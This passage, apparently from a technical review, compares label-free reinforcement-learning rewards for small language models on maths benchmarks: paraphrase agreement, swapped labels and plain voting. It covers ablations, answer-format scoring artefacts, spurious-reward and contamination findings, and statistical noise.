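U-OPSD does better in the last case because its threshold keeps a chance pair of zeros from becoming the label, but a reward could use the same threshold. In the second case, the dense signal may do more harm than a reward, because it trains the model on the steps of the wrong solution as well as its answer. Neither method can correct an error that all eight rollouts share.

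## How much of the reported gain comes from invariance?

Only a small part of the reported gain comes from invariance. In an ablation by Zhang and colleagues, requiring the answers to two wordings of a question to agree adds about one point on average over plain voting on the same questions. Most of the large improvements over untrained models have other causes, including learning to give an answer that the scoring program can read.

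### Extra questions or swapped labels?

Co-rewarding-I makes two changes at once. The paraphrases double the number of training questions, and the labels swap between wordings. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues also ran plain voting on the originals and paraphrases together. This run uses the same questions, but each question gets its label from its own rollouts, so nothing requires the two wordings to agree. The scores are percentage accuracy on MATH500, GSM8K and AMC, in that order:

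| Training on MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting, originals only | 79.8 / 89.8 / 49.1 | 46.8 / 78.8 / 20.5 |
| Plain voting, paraphrases only | 79.2 / 91.5 / 50.8 | 44.0 / 78.9 / 21.2 |
| Plain voting, both | 80.2 / 93.5 / 49.7 | 48.0 / 80.5 / 21.8 |
| Swapped labels, both | 81.2 / 93.7 / 51.2 | 50.2 / 79.5 / 23.8 |

Across the six scores, swapped labels beat plain voting on the original questions by an average of 2.5 points. The extra questions account for 1.5 points of this gain and the swap for the other 1.0. On GSM8K, the extra questions produce 3.7 points of Qwen's 3.9-point gain, and the swap lowers Llama's score by 1.1 points. On MATH500 and AMC, most of the gain comes from the swap.

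The comparison also covers AIME, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. Across all eight benchmarks and both models, swapping beats plain voting on the same questions in 11 of 16 cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that swapping also plays a key role in preventing collapse, which extra data alone does not do.

### Does a stronger demand for agreement help more?

A similar ablation by Wang and colleagues gives the opposite result for swapping. They kept the rest of Self-Harmony and changed only the source of the labels:

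| Source of the label | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same wording's vote | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| The other wording's vote | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| Harmonic mean of both | 78.5 | 79.8 |

Paraphrase quality may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-32B to paraphrase the questions, whereas in Self-Harmony the model being trained writes its own paraphrases. With swapping, a faulty paraphrase can give the original question a wrong label.

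Self-Harmony's theory allows a more direct test. The harmonic mean is one of a family of averages that differ in how they treat disagreement between the two wordings. If invariance is the active ingredient, a stronger penalty for disagreement should give better results. Wang and colleagues compared four of these averages on MATH problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sorted the problems into four groups by whether the model's first majority was strong and whether it was right. These are the averages over the four groups:

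| Rule for choosing the label | Effect of disagreement between wordings | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic mean | Raises an answer's score | 81.3 |
| Arithmetic mean | None | 81.2 |
| Geometric mean | Lowers the score | 81.4 |
| Harmonic mean | Lowers it about twice as much | 83.0 |
| Plain vote on one wording | Not applicable | 81.8 |

The harmonic mean is best in all four groups, but the other rules don't show the expected trend. Favouring disagreement works about as well as ignoring it or penalising it mildly, and all three do slightly worse than a plain vote on one wording. The full objective, which the harmonic mean is supposed to approximate, averages 81.3%. Either only a strong penalty helps, which the theory doesn't explain, or part of the harmonic mean's lead is chance. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

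Wang and colleagues also applied the harmonic rule to untrained models. With 64 or more responses per problem from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it chose the right answer on 59.0% of the 83 AMC problems, compared with 55.4% to 56.6% for plain voting, a lead of two or three problems. After training, a single response from Qwen3-8B-Base was right 59.0% of the time, whether the labels came from the harmonic rule or plain voting. On this test, training taught the model to be about as accurate in one attempt as the rule already was when selecting from many.

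### The same untrained model scores 28% and 85%

Qwen3-8B-Base gets 27.8% on GSM8K before training according to Zhang and colleagues, and 84.8% according to Wang and colleagues. The weights are the same, so the difference must come from how the two groups ran or scored the test. Other models show similar gaps. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy before and after training with plain voting:

| Model | Zhang and colleagues (%) | Wang and colleagues (%) | Yang and colleagues (%) |
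|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 19.6 → 81.6 | 65.6 → 83.8 | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.2 → 90.1 | 55.7 → 93.4 | – |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.8 → 89.8 | 84.8 → 94.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.5 → 82.4 | – | 71.4 → 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 → 84.5 | – | 78.8 → 86.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.7 → 78.8 | 16.7 → 86.0 | 73.6 → 77.9 |

Before training, the three groups' scores for the same model differ by up to 57 points. After training, they differ by at most eight, although Wang and colleagues trained on the GSM8K test questions and the other two groups trained on MATH. The simplest explanation is that the untrained models often reach the right answer but don't format it as a particular scoring program expects. Zhang and colleagues scored GSM8K with the lighteval library, while Wang and colleagues used the checker from their training software.

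Voting is well suited to fixing this problem because a response without a readable answer can't match the majority, so it gets no reward. Confidence rewards don't require a readable answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed at 16.7% on GSM8K with either self-certainty or negative entropy as the reward, while voting raised it to 86.0%.

The same model's GPQA score rose 19 points with voting, from 3.0% to 22.3%. That is still no better than guessing, which gets about 25% because GPQA questions have four options.

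For Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K, combining the two groups' figures gives a rough breakdown of the improvement from 27.8% to 93.7% with Co-rewarding-I:

| Step | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, scored by Zhang and colleagues | 27.8 | – |
| Same model, scored by Wang and colleagues | 84.8 | 56.9 |
| Plain voting on the original questions | 89.8 | 5.0 |
| Paraphrases as extra training questions | 93.5 | 3.7 |
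| Swapped labels | 93.7 | 0.2 |

The second row uses a different scoring program, so the split between the first two gains is approximate. The last two gains come from a single set of experiments.

Format problems can also distort comparisons between trained models. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Open-RS with self-certainty, it scored 73.2% on MATH500 but only 33.4% on GSM8K. Weak mathematical ability can't explain the lower score, because GSM8K is much easier. The same model showed a milder version of this pattern when trained on DAPO-14k with plain voting. In that setting, Co-rewarding-II led voting by 28 points on GSM8K but by only 4.4 on MATH500, so the GSM8K lead is probably due largely to answer format.

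### Random rewards and memorised benchmarks

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, published in June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several deliberately poor rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
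| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Known answers | 29.1 |

A random reward produced a gain almost four-fifths as large as the gain from voting. Shao and colleagues argue that training can strengthen useful habits the model already has, whatever the reward. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem in program code without running it, and the share of responses that do this rose from 65% to over 90% with training. Rewards of this kind often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

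Wu, Zhang and colleagues replied a month later in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included popular benchmarks, including MATH-500. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in that data. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, but random or wrong rewards did not. Gains on an old benchmark may therefore partly reflect better recall of problems from the model's pretraining data.

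These findings cast more doubt on the gain over the untrained model than on the difference between two label-free rewards, since both rewards would benefit from the same habits and memorized material. If contamination explained why swapped labels do better, Qwen models should also gain the most from the swap. In Zhang and colleagues' results on MATH500, Co-rewarding-I beats plain voting by an average of 1.2 points for the five Qwen models and by 3.4 points for the Llama model.

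A random reward would still be a useful control because it would show how much of the improvement needs any labels. None of the three papers that compare views in this way lists one among its baselines.

### When other groups rerun the methods

Yang and colleagues reran Co-rewarding-II, the version with a slowly updated teacher, as a competitor to their own method. They followed the original training recipe but used only the harder MATH problems and 12 responses per question instead of eight. The table gives its lead over plain voting, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K and AMC:

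| Model | Original experiments (points) | Rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.9 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | −0.6 |

Across all seven benchmarks in the rerun, which include programming and science, Co-rewarding-II beats plain voting with the two larger models and loses to it with the two smaller ones.

The choice of checkpoint affects these comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' main results, plain voting on Qwen2.5-7B scores 74.4% on MATH-500, only two points below their method. But they also report a gap of about 22 points at the end of training, so the 74.4% must come from an earlier checkpoint. The gap between final checkpoints mostly reflects damage from collapse, most of which is missed when comparing the best checkpoints.

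Someone who can stop training at the right moment therefore gains much less from a second view. Shafayat and colleagues used about 174 labelled problems to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues monitored their runs on the 5,000 labelled problems of the MATH test set, which include the 500 in MATH500. If they used the results to choose checkpoints, the MATH500 scores would be slightly too high for every method.

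Wang and colleagues reran the swapped-label method on five models and six benchmarks. It beat plain voting in 13 of 30 cases, tied in one and lost in 16:

| Benchmark | Average lead of swapped labels (points) | Models on which they did better |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +2.2 | 4 of 5 |
| GSM8K | +1.5 | 5 of 5 |
| AMC | −1.3 | 2 of 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | −3.8 | 2 of 5 |
| AIME 2024 | −3.8 | 0 of 5 |
| GPQA | −6.3 | 0 of 5 |

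Swapping raised scores on the two easier mathematics sets and mostly lowered them elsewhere. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B-Base dropped 12 points and Qwen3-8B-Base dropped 15. Chance agreement between wrong options may explain part of this. The rewriter was also no larger than the model in training, and a small model may not reliably reword a graduate-level physics question correctly. Plain voting also had an advantage because it could use all its responses on a single wording.

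The models in these runs were trained on the benchmark questions themselves, so their scores are limited evidence about reasoning. When rewarded for matching the known answers, Qwen3-8B-Base went from 33.4% to 93.4% on GPQA and from 10.0% to 56.7% on AIME. It had almost certainly memorised many of the answers. A model trained on its own pseudo-labels can memorise those too, so its final score partly measures how many of the labels were right.

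### More reliable answers or more solved problems?

If invariance taught a model to solve new problems, the model should solve more of them even when the untrained one gets many attempts. When Zhang and colleagues trained directly on the AMC questions, they measured this for smaller numbers of attempts as well as for 64. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved at least once by the untrained model, after plain voting and after Co-rewarding-I, in that order:

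| Attempts per problem | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.0 / 63.9 / 60.2 | 61.5 / 73.5 / 68.7 |
| 16 | 66.3 / 67.5 / 60.2 | 73.5 / 72.3 / 74.7 |
| 32 | 74.7 / 78.3 / 71.1 | 79.5 / 80.7 / 81.9 |
| 64 | 75.9 / 85.5 / 73.5 | 86.8 / 85.5 / 84.3 |

With eight attempts, both trained versions solve more problems than the untrained model. With 16, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solves more than the version trained with swapped labels, although that version is far more accurate on a single attempt. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the untrained model catches up by 64 attempts. The swap appears to make answers more reliable without increasing the number of problems the model can solve. For Qwen2.5-7B, it even reduces the number it can solve, since the version trained with swapped labels solves ten fewer problems in 64 attempts than the version trained with plain voting.

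Most other differences on AMC are too small to interpret. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This measures how much the score would typically vary with another set of similar questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Example accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 15 | 6.5 |
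| AMC | 83 | 50 | 5.5 |
| GPQA | 198 | 30 | 3.3 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 80 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90 | 0.8 |

Averaging several attempts per question reduces the error, but it can't make up for having only 30 questions. Comparing two methods on the same questions also removes some of the noise, because the same questions are hard for both. If only one of the two methods is right on $d$ out of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d}/n$.

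Yang and colleagues provide a realistic value for $d$. When they sampled Qwen2.5-7B twice on 500 MATH problems, exactly one of the two answers was right on 19% of them, or 95 problems. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{95}/500$, or 1.9 points, even though both sets of answers came from the same untrained model. Trained models answer more consistently, so the noise between them should be smaller. But in a single comparison, chance could still easily produce a one-point gain on MATH500 from swapping labels.

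On both MATH500 and GSM8K, Co-rewarding-I beat plain voting on the original questions with all six models. If each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about 1.6% of the time on each benchmark, so the lead is probably real, though small. The test that separates the effect of swapping from that of extra data covers only two models, so its estimate of a one-point gain is much less certain.

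### Small models and short answers

The text models in these three papers have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Even in this narrow range, the benefit from comparing wordings shrinks as the models grow. This is Self-Harmony's lead over plain voting in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, averaged over all six benchmarks:

| Model | Average lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 4.0 |
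| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.3 |

With Qwen3-8B-Base, Self-Harmony does about one point worse than plain voting on AIME and GPQA. The model gets most of those questions wrong, so high scores can't explain this result, though they do leave little room for improvement on GSM8K. Larger models may make fewer errors that depend on wording, but five models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger Llama model still gains more than four points.

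The gain shows no such decline when a second model supplies the labels. Yang and colleagues report leads over plain voting of 2.0 and 0.8 points for the two 3-billion-parameter models and 3.4 and 1.6 points for the two larger ones. They also trained models that read images, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and there mutual grading beat plain voting in six of eight comparisons. The average lead over all eight was 1.4 points, or 0.65 without one run in which plain voting made the model worse than before training.

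All of these rewards need final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or the letters of multiple-choice options. Two good essays or two working programs can share almost no wording, so votes can't be counted unless another model first judges which responses are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also test programming, but mostly with models they trained on mathematics.

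That transfer is uneven. With Qwen2.5-7B, Co-rewarding-II scored below plain voting on LiveCodeBench in both the original experiments (8.3% against 15.5%) and the rerun by Yang and colleagues (15.4% against 24.3%). Zhang and colleagues say that their methods preserve the ability to follow instructions, which is largely true for the Qwen models, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 57.3% to 48.9% on IFEval after training on MATH with Co-rewarding-I. Training with plain voting or known answers caused similar losses, so agreement between wordings did not cause the drop or prevent it.
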